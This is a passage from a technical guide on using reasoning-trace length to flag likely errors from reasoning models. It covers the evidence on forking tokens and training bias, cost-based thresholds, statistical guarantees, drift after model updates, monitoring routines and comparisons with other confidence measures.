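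A user sees one attempt at one question, so a fixed threshold cannot separate these two sources of length. LN-Super-49B's traces averaged 11,100 tokens when it got easy mathematics questions wrong and 12,400 when it got hard ones right. Any threshold low enough to flag the typical error on an easy question also flags the typical correct answer on a hard one. The same problem occurs with R1-32B, whose averages were 13,700 and 14,400 tokens.

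### Hesitation, or just more words

Long traces may also reflect uncertainty. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. *Entropy* measures how spread out those probabilities are. Two tokens at 50% each give an entropy of 1 bit, while a split of 99% and 1% gives 0.08 bits. A *forking token* tends to appear where entropy is high and the text could easily have continued differently. In reasoning models, "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" are forking tokens.

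Devic and colleagues counted how often the 50 highest-entropy tokens appeared in each trace. In reasoning models, the median Spearman (rank) correlation between this count and trace length was well above 0.8 across their ten datasets. For OpenThinker2, the count separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as length did, with an average AUROC of 0.738 against 0.728. Combining the two gave 0.739, so they carry almost the same information. Counting only the best single word for each dataset, usually "maybe", did nearly as well, with an average of 0.724, although picking the word after seeing the results inflates that figure.

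Devic and colleagues conclude that forking tokens are a key reason why length helps identify unreliable answers. An uncertain model tries more directions, and each one adds text. If so, a flag based on length should catch errors the model was uncertain about but miss confident ones.

Althoubi argues that counting hedging words adds no information beyond length. A long trace contains more of almost every common word, so a count of "wait" may just be a rough measure of length. On MATH-500, counting hedging expressions in Qwen3-8B's output gave an AUROC of 0.807. When Althoubi subtracted the number of hedges expected from each output's length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance.

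This is a good reason not to add a hedge counter to a length flag, but it doesn't show whether hesitation causes the length. Suppose every "wait" starts a 200-token check, and traces differ in length only because some contain more checks. Length would then predict the number of hedges perfectly, and subtracting the number expected from length would leave nothing, even though hesitation caused all the extra length. Althoubi's calculation would give much the same result whether or not hesitation was the cause.

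A more informative comparison would count a word unrelated to doubt, such as "the". If "the" separated right answers from wrong ones as well as "maybe" does, the forking-token explanation would lose much of its support. However, Devic and colleagues report that tokens with higher entropy tend to make better signals, which would be odd if any common word worked equally well.

Even when studies control for length, wrong traces often contain more hesitation. Hassid and colleagues grouped traces of similar length and counted words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively". Correct traces had fewer of these words in every case except R1-670B on mathematics. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared hedges per thousand characters, controlling for length, model and question. Wrong answers had more hedges on the H-ARC task, but the result on a second task was too imprecise to show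 a difference.

The clearest differences come near the end of the trace. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) compared long and short traces at the same fraction of completion. By one of its measures, the chance of backtracking in the last stretch of a trace on the 2024 AIME was 21% to 25% for wrong answers and 4% to 5% for correct ones. *From Stories to Features* (2026) looked at Qwen3-8B's internal activity instead of its words. Features associated with uncertainty started at similar levels in right and wrong traces, then dropped sharply near the end of the right ones but stayed high in the wrong ones.

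These results support a modest version of the idea that length reflects doubt. The model keeps writing until it settles on an answer, and it tends to write more when it can't settle on one. But length alone doesn't show whether a long trace reached a settled answer or stopped without one, and stopping without one seems to be what matters.

More technical signals can also be confounded with length. One popular method averages the model's confidence in its own tokens over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores a trace by its lowest average. A long trace contains more windows, so its lowest average tends to be lower by chance alone. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) tested the method on 500 mathematics problems with a small reasoning model and found that the score carried no information about correctness once length was accounted for.

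### A side effect of training

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program scores the answer, and training makes the tokens in good answers more likely and those in bad answers less likely. One widely used method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), takes a group of attempts at the same question and gives each an *advantage*, which is positive if the attempt scored above the group's average and negative if below. It then divides the advantage by the number of tokens in the attempt.

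That division treats long and short answers differently. Suppose that a correct answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one has −1. Each token then receives this much encouragement or discouragement:

| | 500-token response | 5,000-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.002 | +0.0002 |
| Wrong | −0.002 | −0.0002 |

Per token, training discourages the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly as the short one, and encourages the short correct answer ten times as strongly as the long one. Over many rounds, the model's correct answers should become shorter and its wrong answers longer.

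Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias. They also found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method whose formula doesn't include it. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes the division. When they trained a small Qwen2.5 model with each method, its wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO than with GRPO.

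Training can therefore change the gap in length between right and wrong answers, though how much depends on the method and the model. Nohara and colleagues saw a large gap in one small model when it was trained with GRPO and with another method that divides by length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias has little effect in GRPO, because right and wrong samples roughly balance, but a larger effect in GSPO, a related method.

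If this bias were the main cause, a developer could remove the length signal by changing one line of code. Devic and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each method. Length's average AUROC on their ten datasets rose from 0.558 before training to 0.585 with GRPO and 0.591 with Dr. GRPO. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the division by length, but it is weak in all three cases. About 70% of the improvement with Dr. GRPO comes from two datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA.

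Devic and colleagues also point to Skywork-OR1, whose developers left out the division. Its length signal is stronger, but it is a less clean test because it started from a model trained on R1's traces. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, so Skywork-OR1 could have inherited long wrong answers from R1. The Gemma-3 models are better evidence. Length flagged their wrong answers very well on mathematics, and if Althoubi is right that they had no reasoning training, GRPO cannot explain their results.

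The bias probably widens a gap in reasoning length that would exist anyway. The gap a flag depends on can therefore change with a new version, even if the model's accuracy stays the same.

### Wrong turns and needless steps

A trace can also be long because much of it makes no progress toward the right answer. Wang and colleagues cut off wrong responses after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their length, had the model continue from there, and compared its accuracy with that of fresh attempts. For most of the wrong responses, accuracy had already dropped markedly by the 20% mark. The model often wrote much more after that point without recovering.

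Feng and colleagues studied the dead ends by using the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark the abandoned branches. The share of steps in abandoned branches predicted errors more consistently than length did, for all ten models on both mathematics and science.

They then edited traces that had ended in wrong answers. When they cut off 80 R1 traces just after the last abandoned branch and had the model continue, it reached the right answer 9.7% of the time. When they removed that branch as well, the rate rose to 23.8%. In 160 traces from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, removing the branch raised the rate from 16.5% to 27.3%. Abandoned branches therefore seem to do some harm to the reasoning that follows them. But even with the branch removed, roughly three-quarters of the traces still led to wrong answers.

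The two studies appear to disagree about timing because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues found that early mistakes cause most of the harm, whereas Feng and colleagues found almost no correlation between correctness and how early the first abandoned step came. Feng and colleagues count only abandoned branches as failures, so a false assumption that the model never drops counts as a successful step. A model that detects it is stuck will write more, which gives a length flag a fair chance of catching the problem, but a model that follows a false assumption straight to an answer may write no more than usual.

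*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) offers some support for the idea that the model is stuck and searching for an approach. New hypotheses appeared on average 47% of the way through wrong traces, compared with 35% for correct ones, possibly because the model starts speculating after its earlier attempts fail.

Models also keep writing after they have found the answer. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) looked for the first step containing the correct answer in three models' responses to MATH-500. In more than half of the correct responses, many more steps followed it. In one example, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. Some of the extra text may be useful checking, since the first appearance of an answer can be a guess. But *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*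 (2026) cites earlier work in which stopping the reasoning early and making the model answer often left the answer unchanged.

When a model keeps writing after it reaches the solution, its correct traces get longer, which weakens the link between length and error. This may be one reason *U-Space* (2026) found substantial overlap between the lengths of correct and wrong traces on four benchmarks, even though the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. A warning flag based on length will raise many false alarms for a model that habitually checks its work extensively.

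### Shortening the trace

Comparisons between attempts show that, among finished traces, the shorter ones are more often right. They don't show that a model would make fewer mistakes if it wrote less, because they don't test what happens when a model is made to write shorter traces. Feng and colleagues describe their gains from choosing traces by length as causal evidence. This goes too far, because choosing by any sign of correctness would raise accuracy, even if that sign didn't cause the answers to be right.

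Experiments that change reasoning length give mixed results. On 100 MATH-500 problems, Huang and colleagues compared ordinary sampling from a 7-billion-parameter model with two search methods that shorten its reasoning. One method uses only the probability of the next token, while the other uses the average probability of the whole sequence so far.

| Method | Average length of reasoning | Accuracy |
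|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 3,126 tokens | 84% |
| Search by next token | 1,712 tokens | 79% |
| Search by whole sequence | 2,213 tokens | 92% |

Both methods cut the reasoning considerably, but only one improved accuracy. (With 100 problems, the drop from 84% to 79% could be chance.)

Training a model to write less also has unpredictable effects on accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained versions of the same models with different length penalties and found that accuracy was often highest at an intermediate length. For Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2024 AIME, the best penalised version scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version with no penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. On the 2025 AIME, however, the same model's accuracy kept rising with length, from 13.3% to 21.5%. Hassid and colleagues found that training a 32-billion-parameter model on short traces instead of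 randomly chosen ones raised its average accuracy on mathematics only slightly, from 56.3% to 57.9%.

Developers have good reasons to shorten reasoning, since shorter traces cost less and give users faster answers. If a developer caps the number of tokens or tells the model to be brief, fewer traces will be long enough to trigger a length flag. Some errors may also disappear, but those that remain are more likely to reach users without a warning.

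## Setting the threshold and keeping it valid

A model's reasoning can get shorter without becoming more accurate, so no single length threshold stays valid permanently. Each model and each use needs its own. To set one, the builder chooses a unit of length, labels a sample of answers as right or wrong, estimates how the chance of error changes with length, and flags answers whose chance of error is high enough to justify a check. The builder then uses a separate set of labelled answers to count the errors the flag misses.

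### Tokens, characters or seconds

Tokens are usually the best unit when the developer hides the trace. According to *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who use its Claude models, each response can include the number of tokens the raw reasoning took, even if the user sees only a summary. But a token count also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that a new tokenizer could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text.

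At four characters per token, the 5,000-character threshold of Moëll and colleagues is 1,250 tokens. If a new tokenizer produced 1.35 times as many tokens, traces of 3,700 characters would reach it. Under the lognormal curves for R1's traces, the false alarm rate would rise from 20% to 38%, even though the model had written the same text.

Counting characters avoids this problem, but the count then depends on language and notation. A Chinese sentence has far fewer characters than its English translation, and a formula in symbols usually has fewer than the same formula in words. The count also requires the full trace, because a summary's length depends mostly on how the summary was written.

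Seconds are the worst of the three because they vary with the hardware, the number of other users and any time the model spends waiting for a search or a program to finish. They make sense only for a builder who can't get either of the other counts.

### Turning length into a probability

The labelled answers should come from a random sample of real questions from the intended use, answered with the product's own prompt and settings. User corrections are a poor substitute because people check flagged answers more often than unflagged ones, so they are less likely to find errors the flag missed.

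The simplest way to turn length into a probability of error is to sort the answers by length, divide them into bins and compute the share of wrong answers in each. Suppose five bins of 100 answers each, from shortest to longest, contain 2, 5, 4, 12 and 30 wrong answers. The dip from 5 to 4 is almost certainly chance, since 5 errors in 100 are compatible with any true rate from about 1.6% to 11%.

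*Isotonic regression* removes such dips by fitting the closest curve that never falls as length increases. Here it would merge the second and third bins at 4.5% and leave the others unchanged. In practice it is fitted to individual answers and the data determine the steps, so the builder doesn't have to choose bins. It assumes that longer reasoning is never safer, which was not true of the hardest GPQA questions that Hassid and colleagues tested, so it helps to look at the plain bins first.

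The lognormal curves for R1 show how such a conversion might look. Each figure is the chance that an answer is wrong given its exact trace length.

| Reasoning length (characters) | Chance of error if 7% of all answers are wrong | Chance of error if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 1.7% | 9% |
| 4,000 | 4% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 8% | 34% |
| 6,000 | 14% | 47% |
| 8,000 | 26% | 67% |
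| 10,000 | 39% | 78% |

An answer at the 5,000-character threshold has an 8% chance of being wrong. The average for flagged answers is higher, at 23%, because it includes much longer traces. Both figures change with the base rate of errors.

### Weighing needless checks against missed errors

Whether an 8% chance of error justifies a warning depends on the resources a check uses and the harm it could prevent. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is wrong. Let $C_{\text{fa}}$ be the loss from checking an answer that turns out to be right, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ how much greater the loss is when an error goes uncaught than when a check catches it.

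A flag on a right answer wastes a check, so flagging has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{fa}}$. Leaving the answer unflagged has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is worthwhile when

$$p\,C_{\text{miss}}\ \ge\ (1-p)\,C_{\text{fa}},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\ \ge\ \frac{C_{\text{fa}}}{C_{\text{fa}}+C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

A student using the model to revise for an exam is a low-stakes case. A needless check takes 5 minutes, and a missed error causes 15 minutes of confusion later. Under the rule, an answer is flagged if its chance of being wrong is at least 5/(5 + 15) = 25%. With R1's curves and a 7% base rate, that means flagging traces of about 7,800 characters or more.

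Now suppose that a pharmacist uses the model for questions about drug doses. A check still takes 5 minutes, but the pharmacist values avoiding a missed error at 8 hours of work. The required probability falls to 5/485, or about 1%, and the threshold to about 2,600 characters. This table gives the expected cost in minutes per 100 answers, counting needless checks and missed errors:

| | No flag | Check every answer | Flag at 5,000 characters | Flag where the rule says |
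|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam revision | 105 | 465 | 116 | 81 |
| Drug doses | 3,360 | 465 | 872 | 364 |

A flag set at 5,000 characters of reasoning is slightly worse for the student than no flag, and nearly twice as bad for the pharmacist as checking everything. That threshold is right only if a missed error is about 11 times as bad as a needless check.

The pharmacist's flag would appear on about two-thirds of all answers, and its advantage over checking everything is small. That advantage also depends on knowing where the chance of error falls below 1%, and seven wrong answers are too few to show this. If a missed error were as bad as 100 hours of work, the threshold would drop to about 1,300 characters and the flag would appear on 95% of right answers, so it would make more sense to check every answer.

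The rule also assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks find only half the errors, a flag prevents half as much harm, and the probability of error needed to justify it doubles.

### Fixed and percentile cutoffs

Applying the cost rule separately to each model and task takes many labelled answers. A fixed cutoff, such as 6,000 tokens everywhere, is much simpler but works badly because reasoning length varies so much by model and task. On the same MMLU-Pro questions, Althoubi measured an average of 3,186 tokens for Qwen3-32B and 8,111 for Olmo-3-Think-7B. Qwen3-32B averaged 14,535 on AIME. A 6,000-token cutoff would flag typical answers from Olmo on MMLU-Pro and from Qwen3 on AIME, but it would pass a Qwen3 answer on MMLU-Pro with a trace nearly twice the usual length.

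A percentile cutoff flags, say, the longest 20% of traces for each model on each task. The builder can set it from ordinary logs without knowing which answers are right, but it flags the same share of answers however often the model is wrong. With a 20% cutoff, at least nine in ten flags are false alarms if 2% of answers are wrong, and the flag misses at least half of the errors if 40% are wrong. It is still a reasonable stopgap until the builder has enough labels for the cost rule.

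The threshold also has to come from the right task. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, set a percentile cutoff for each of 12 reasoning models from their traces on 200 grade-school mathematics problems. For at most 5% of new traces to exceed the cutoff, the method sets it at the length of the 191st-shortest of these 200 calibration traces. A new trace then has a 10 in 201 chance of exceeding the cutoff, as long as it is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 201 traces is equally likely.

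The cutoffs worked well on similar problems, where 4.5% of traces on answerable questions exceeded them. The share was 0.6% on an easier set, 20.7% on harder competition problems, and 12.9% on the mathematics questions in MMLU. The guarantee was mathematically sound, but it required the new questions to be exchangeable with those used to set the cutoffs, and they were not.

### Bounding the unflagged error rate

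The conversion from length to probability is an estimate, so the builder measures how many errors the flag misses on labelled answers not used to set the threshold. If 300 unflagged answers include no errors, that supports an error rate below 1% among unflagged answers, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct answers in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%, and it would be lower if the rate were higher.

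Every error found raises the number of labels needed:

| Errors among the unflagged answers | Unflagged answers needed to support "under 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

These numbers come from the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes as key to choosing such a threshold. With $k$ errors among $n$ unflagged answers, the upper limit is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$.

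A flag that is good enough can still easily fail this test. If the true error rate among unflagged answers is 0.5%, a sample of 300 contains at least one error about 78% of the time. R1's flag at 5,000 characters has an estimated rate of about 2%, so more labels wouldn't support a claim of "under 1%". It would need roughly 1,000 unflagged answers to have an even chance of passing a test for "under 3%".

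The bound applies to a threshold fixed in advance. A builder who tries twenty thresholds on the same answers and keeps the best is more likely to choose one that looks good only by chance. *Learn then Test*, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects for this by treating each threshold as a separate hypothesis test. In one version, the builder lists the thresholds in advance, starts with the lowest (provided it leaves enough answers unflagged to test), moves up the list until one fails, and uses the last one that passed.

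This procedure can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time, no matter how many thresholds follow. According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), the guarantee holds even if the error rate does not rise steadily with the threshold.

*Conformal risk control*, a related method, does require a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. The share of all answers that are both wrong and unflagged meets this condition, because raising the threshold never reduces the number of unflagged errors. With 500 labelled answers and a limit of 1%, the method picks the highest threshold that leaves at most 4 wrong answers unflagged, since (4 + 1)/(500 + 1) is just under 1%. Its guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, which is weaker than 95% confidence in one particular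 threshold.

The unflagged error rate can fall as the threshold rises, if the newly unflagged answers are mostly right. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) warns that the standard theorem therefore does not apply directly to this rate. Another difficulty, noted in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), is that the rate's denominator, the number of unflagged answers, also varies by chance. Newer methods can handle this, such as SCoRE, which controls the risk among the cases a system chooses to trust (Bai and Jin, *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, 2026). For a simple length flag, though, Learn then Test with the Clopper–Pearson bound is probably enough.

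All these guarantees assume that future answers are exchangeable with the labelled ones, so they no longer hold when the model, its settings or the mix of questions changes. They also apply only to the overall error rate. If 90% of questions are about common conditions, with an unflagged error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are about rare ones, with a rate of 5%, the overall rate is 0.95%. A claim of "under 1%" would be true of the product as a whole but would badly mislead anyone asking about a rare condition. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* raises the same problem, and the simplest remedy is to label enough answers in each important group.

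### Guarantees for stopping a model's reasoning

Researchers have used these methods to decide when a model should stop reasoning, but the resulting guarantees cover different mistakes from those that matter for a length flag.

In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to save tokens by stopping the model once further reasoning would no longer change its answer. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to predict whether its current answer would match its final one, and used Learn then Test to set the stopping threshold. This cut reasoning tokens by up to 60% on questions like those used for calibration, and by up to 20% on other benchmarks.

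A guarantee that a model's answer won't change doesn't ensure that the answer is right, because the model can settle on a wrong one. Wu and colleagues also tried a classifier that predicted correctness. It was overconfident, partly because the test questions included some the model could not solve.

Their method would also interfere with a length flag by cutting the traces that the flag relies on. On GPQA-Diamond, it tended to cut the longest traces first, along with those where the model was failing to make progress.

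Xie and colleagues wanted to stop models from reasoning at length about questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Their guarantee limits how often the method stops on an answerable question, so it resembles a limit on false alarms. It doesn't limit the share of unanswerable questions that get through. Reasoning length flagged only 9% to 62% of the unanswerable questions on the four test sets.

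A signal based on wording did better. Xie and colleagues compiled 102 phrases such as "cannot determine" and "missing information", and every 250 tokens they checked how densely these had appeared so far. With a threshold set on the same grade-school problems, this method stopped the model on 49% to 75% of the unanswerable questions and only 3% to 6% of the answerable ones. Unlike a count of hedging words, density doesn't automatically rise with length. But the method detects missing information, and a model can get a complete question wrong without writing any of these phrases.

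### Moving a flag to another task or model

Althoubi's results suggest that reusing a threshold from a similar product is risky even if the model stays the same. The AUROC of length fell from MATH-500 to the four other benchmarks in all eight model configurations, by between 0.079 and 0.220. Length was the only signal in the comparison whose AUROC fell in all eight configurations. The average log-probability of the model's tokens (a measure of how much probability the model assigned to its own words) separated right answers from wrong ones better on the new benchmarks in six of the eight.

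Ranking answers by length involves no fitting, so a poor fit can't explain the fall in AUROC. Recalibrating on the new task would correct the probabilities but wouldn't restore the lost AUROC.

Althoubi also tested whether calibration carries over between model families, using a formula that combines six signals, including length, into a probability. The table gives the expected calibration error when Althoubi fitted the formula on one family and applied it to another. All figures come from benchmarks not used for fitting.

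| Family used to fit the formula | Applied to Gemma-3 | Applied to Olmo-3 | Applied to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.148 | 0.343 | 0.142 |
| Olmo-3 | 0.264 | 0.097 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3 | 0.189 | 0.097 | 0.099 |

In the worst of six transfers, a formula fitted on Gemma-3 had an error of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for Olmo-3's own formula. Its AUROC was still 0.837, compared with 0.870, so it ranked answers nearly as well but gave very wrong probabilities. The formula fitted on Qwen3, however, was as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as Olmo-3's own.

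A conversion based on length alone would probably transfer between models less well than these formulas. Gemma-3-12B averaged 563 tokens on MMLU-Pro, about a fourteenth of Olmo-3-Think-7B's average. A length threshold suited to Gemma-3 would flag nearly all of Olmo-3's answers.

### Settings and updates that change trace length

A flag can go wrong even when it is used with only one model and one task, because programmers can choose how much current models reason. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* describes five effort levels, from "low" to "max", which guide the model but set no strict token budget. Claude Opus 5 uses high effort by default and Opus 5.5 uses medium, so a product that never sets the level would drop from high to medium when its builder switched to the newer model.

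Setting the level explicitly doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same level produces a different amount of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5. Anthropic advises programmers to test the levels again on each of these newer models. OpenAI's models also differ from one another. According to the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, GPT-6.1 Terra reasons at medium effort by default and lets the programmer turn reasoning off, while GPT-6.1 Sol always reasons.

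Reasoning length also varies between requests when the setting stays the same. With *adaptive thinking*, Claude models decide for each request whether to reason and for how long, and they may skip reasoning on a question that looks simple. If the question is harder than it looks and the model answers it wrongly, the trace has zero length and the error isn't flagged. The builder should treat answers without reasoning as a separate group and measure how often they are wrong.

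Anthropic's guide adds that the amount of reasoning per request tends to fall as a conversation gets longer. A threshold set on single questions may therefore miss more errors late in a conversation. The user's own words matter as well. On many Claude models, adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message discourages reasoning, so a user in a hurry could turn off the warning without knowing it. (Anthropic says that this phrase doesn't work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5 or Fable 5.2.)

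Training a model to use fewer tokens can change some traces much more than others. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* compares GPT-5-Codex, a coding model, with GPT-5 on requests from OpenAI employees. GPT-5-Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens on the 10% of requests with the least output, but worked twice as long on the 10% with the most. A builder couldn't correct a threshold for such a change by multiplying it by a single number.

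A builder also can't count on noticing the change. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. Its tests had indicated that this would reduce performance slightly and waiting time a lot. It restored the higher default on April 7 after users complained. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes this change and two others that affected quality in the same weeks, and says that Anthropic's internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. For about five weeks, the traces checked by a length flag in such a tool would have been shorter, and errors perhaps slightly more common.

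### What a 40% cut does to the flag

Suppose that an update shortens every R1 trace by 40% and leaves all the answers the same. A trace now needs to have been about 8,300 characters long before the update to reach 5,000 after it. The lognormal curves give these results at a 7% base rate:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 77% | 38% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 4% |
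| Share of all answers flagged | 24% | 6% |
| Flag precision | 23% | 44% |
| Unflagged error rate | 2.1% | 4.6% |

The flag now misses most errors, and unflagged answers are wrong more than twice as often as before. Users may still think it has improved, because it interrupts them less often and nearly half of the answers it flags are in fact wrong. Complaints about false alarms would go down. A builder who monitored only AUROC would also miss the problem, because the update doesn't change the order of the lengths and so AUROC stays at 0.87.

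In this example, lowering the threshold to 3,000 characters restores the original rates exactly, and a percentile cutoff recomputed from new traces would make this adjustment automatically. Real updates are unlikely to change trace lengths so uniformly.

### A monitoring routine

For every answer, the builder should log the reasoning length, whether the flag appeared, and the versions of the model, prompt and effort setting. The share of answers flagged each day is then the earliest warning of trouble, and it needs no labels. A fall from 24% to 6% would be obvious within about 100 answers. Plotting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of length for each task also helps, because an average can hide a change like the one in GPT-5-Codex.

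A change in these figures could come from the model or from its users. To tell which, the builder can keep a fixed set of a few hundred questions with known answers and run it every week and before any planned change to the model, prompt or settings. If lengths change on the fixed set, the model or its settings have changed. If they change only in real use, people are probably asking different questions.

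Neither check measures false reassurance directly, so someone also has to label a random sample of unflagged answers from real use. In the example, a sample of 300 should contain about 6 errors before the update and about 14 after it. An alarm set at 11 errors would go off about 80% of the time after the update, and about 6% of the time if nothing had changed. High-risk groups of questions need their own samples.

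When an alarm goes off, the builder can temporarily reset the threshold to its old percentile on the fixed set, but should withdraw any promise such as "under 1%" until new labels support it. The same applies to every new model version, even if no alarm has gone off. If length no longer separates right answers from wrong ones on the fixed set, moving the threshold won't help, and the builder should turn the flag off.

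## Comparing length with calibrated confidence measures

A builder who has to turn off a length flag can replace length with another measure or combine the two. Researchers usually call the alternatives confidence or uncertainty measures, but like length, nearly all of them are uncalibrated until someone fits them to labelled answers. They differ mainly in how well they rank answers, what access they require and how many extra model calls they take.

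### Scoring a single answer

Verbalized confidence takes the least work. The builder includes a line in the prompt asking for a percentage, which adds a few tokens and works with any model. The usual failure is overconfidence. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025 and found that they often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

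How overconfident a model is depends on the task. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured an ECE of 0.082 for R1 on GPQA-Diamond but 0.324 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, only 30% of which R1 answered correctly. Two models can also rank answers equally well but differ in calibration. On GPQA-Diamond, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.790 for a 32-billion-parameter Skywork model and 0.793 for R1, but Skywork's ECE was 0.174, about twice R1's.

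Reasoning models also rarely decline to answer. On two factual tests, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined 2,492 questions, while two reasoning models from the same family declined 76 and 63. The reasoning models' accuracy was only 1 or 2 percentage points higher, so most of the extra answers were wrong.

Another group of measures uses the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. *Predictive entropy* averages the entropy of those probabilities over the trace:

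$$\bar H=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$. A close relative averages the log-probability of the tokens the model actually wrote. Both come free with the answer, but only if the builder can see the probabilities. According to Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, commercial reasoning services do not provide them for reasoning tokens.

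Token probabilities describe uncertainty about the next word, not uncertainty about the answer. A model may give two synonyms equal probability even when the facts are clear, or write a false statement in very predictable words. The probability of the final answer token is especially hard to interpret, because the trace has usually reached its conclusion by then. Althoubi found that the AUROC of answer-token entropy ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks for a single model.

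Even the direction of such a signal can be unclear. When Althoubi fitted a formula combining six signals for Qwen3-8B, the answer's log-probability had a weight of −0.176 with reasoning on and +0.129 with it off. Althoubi concludes that more probable answers were more likely to be wrong when the model reasoned, but the negative weight doesn't quite show that, because the other five signals may already capture the useful information in the log-probability.

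Some methods have the model process its own answer again. *P(True)* prompts the model to label its answer true or false and uses the probability of "true" as the score. This takes one extra call and access to that probability. *TokUR*, which requires access to the model's weights, runs the finished text through the model five more times, once normally and four times with small random changes to the weights, and measures how much the token probabilities change.

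### Asking the same question several times

If a model gives the same answer to a question on every attempt, that answer is more likely to be right. *Agreement* is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. Measuring it requires no access to the model's inner workings, but eight attempts take about eight times as much computation as one. In Althoubi's tests, agreement ranked answers better than length did. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning, agreement had an AUROC of 0.918 on MATH-500 and 0.805 on the other four benchmarks, compared with 0.868 and 0.739 for length.

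Agreement fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, and reasoning makes this more common. Althoubi took pairs of wrong answers to the same problem and measured how often they matched. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, they matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would match 33% of the time. The match rate rose with reasoning on all five benchmarks, for both sizes of Qwen3.

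The share of matching answers is not a probability of being right, either. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. (Students on a graduate course collected those answers without recording the exact model versions, so the figure is rough.)

Agreement also requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and option letters but hard for sentences. *Semantic entropy* handles sentences by using a second language model to group the answers by meaning, then computing the entropy of the groups. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The semantic entropy is then

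$$-(0.7\log_2 0.7+0.2\log_2 0.2+0.1\log_2 0.1)\approx 1.16\text{ bits}.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give 0 bits, and ten with all different meanings give about 3.3 bits. Some versions weight each answer by its probability, which requires access to token probabilities.

Semantic entropy is also 0 bits when a model repeats the same mistake in every sample. Althoubi reports that Tan and colleagues (2025) separated errors that were the same in all fifteen samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varied errors with an AUROC of 0.882, but the repeated ones with an AUROC of only 0.461, slightly worse than chance. A length flag might catch some of these repeated errors, since the model can write a long trace on every attempt and still reach the same wrong answer.

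### Probes and other readings of internal activity

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. The builder fits it to several hundred labelled answers, using the activity recorded at one point in each trace, typically the end. Scoring a new answer then takes almost no time. The method needs labels and access to the model's internal activity, which rules it out for most commercial models.

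Probes work well on the task they were fitted to and much less well on others. *U-Space* tested three kinds on three models, using 256 answers from one benchmark to fit each probe and another 256 to choose its settings. Average AUROCs were 0.75 to 0.82 on the same benchmark and 0.60 to 0.69 on three others. One probe fitted to trivia questions scored 0.5 on all the other benchmarks. A simpler method only compares the model's average internal activity for right and wrong answers, and its AUROC fell much less, by 0.014 to 0.041.

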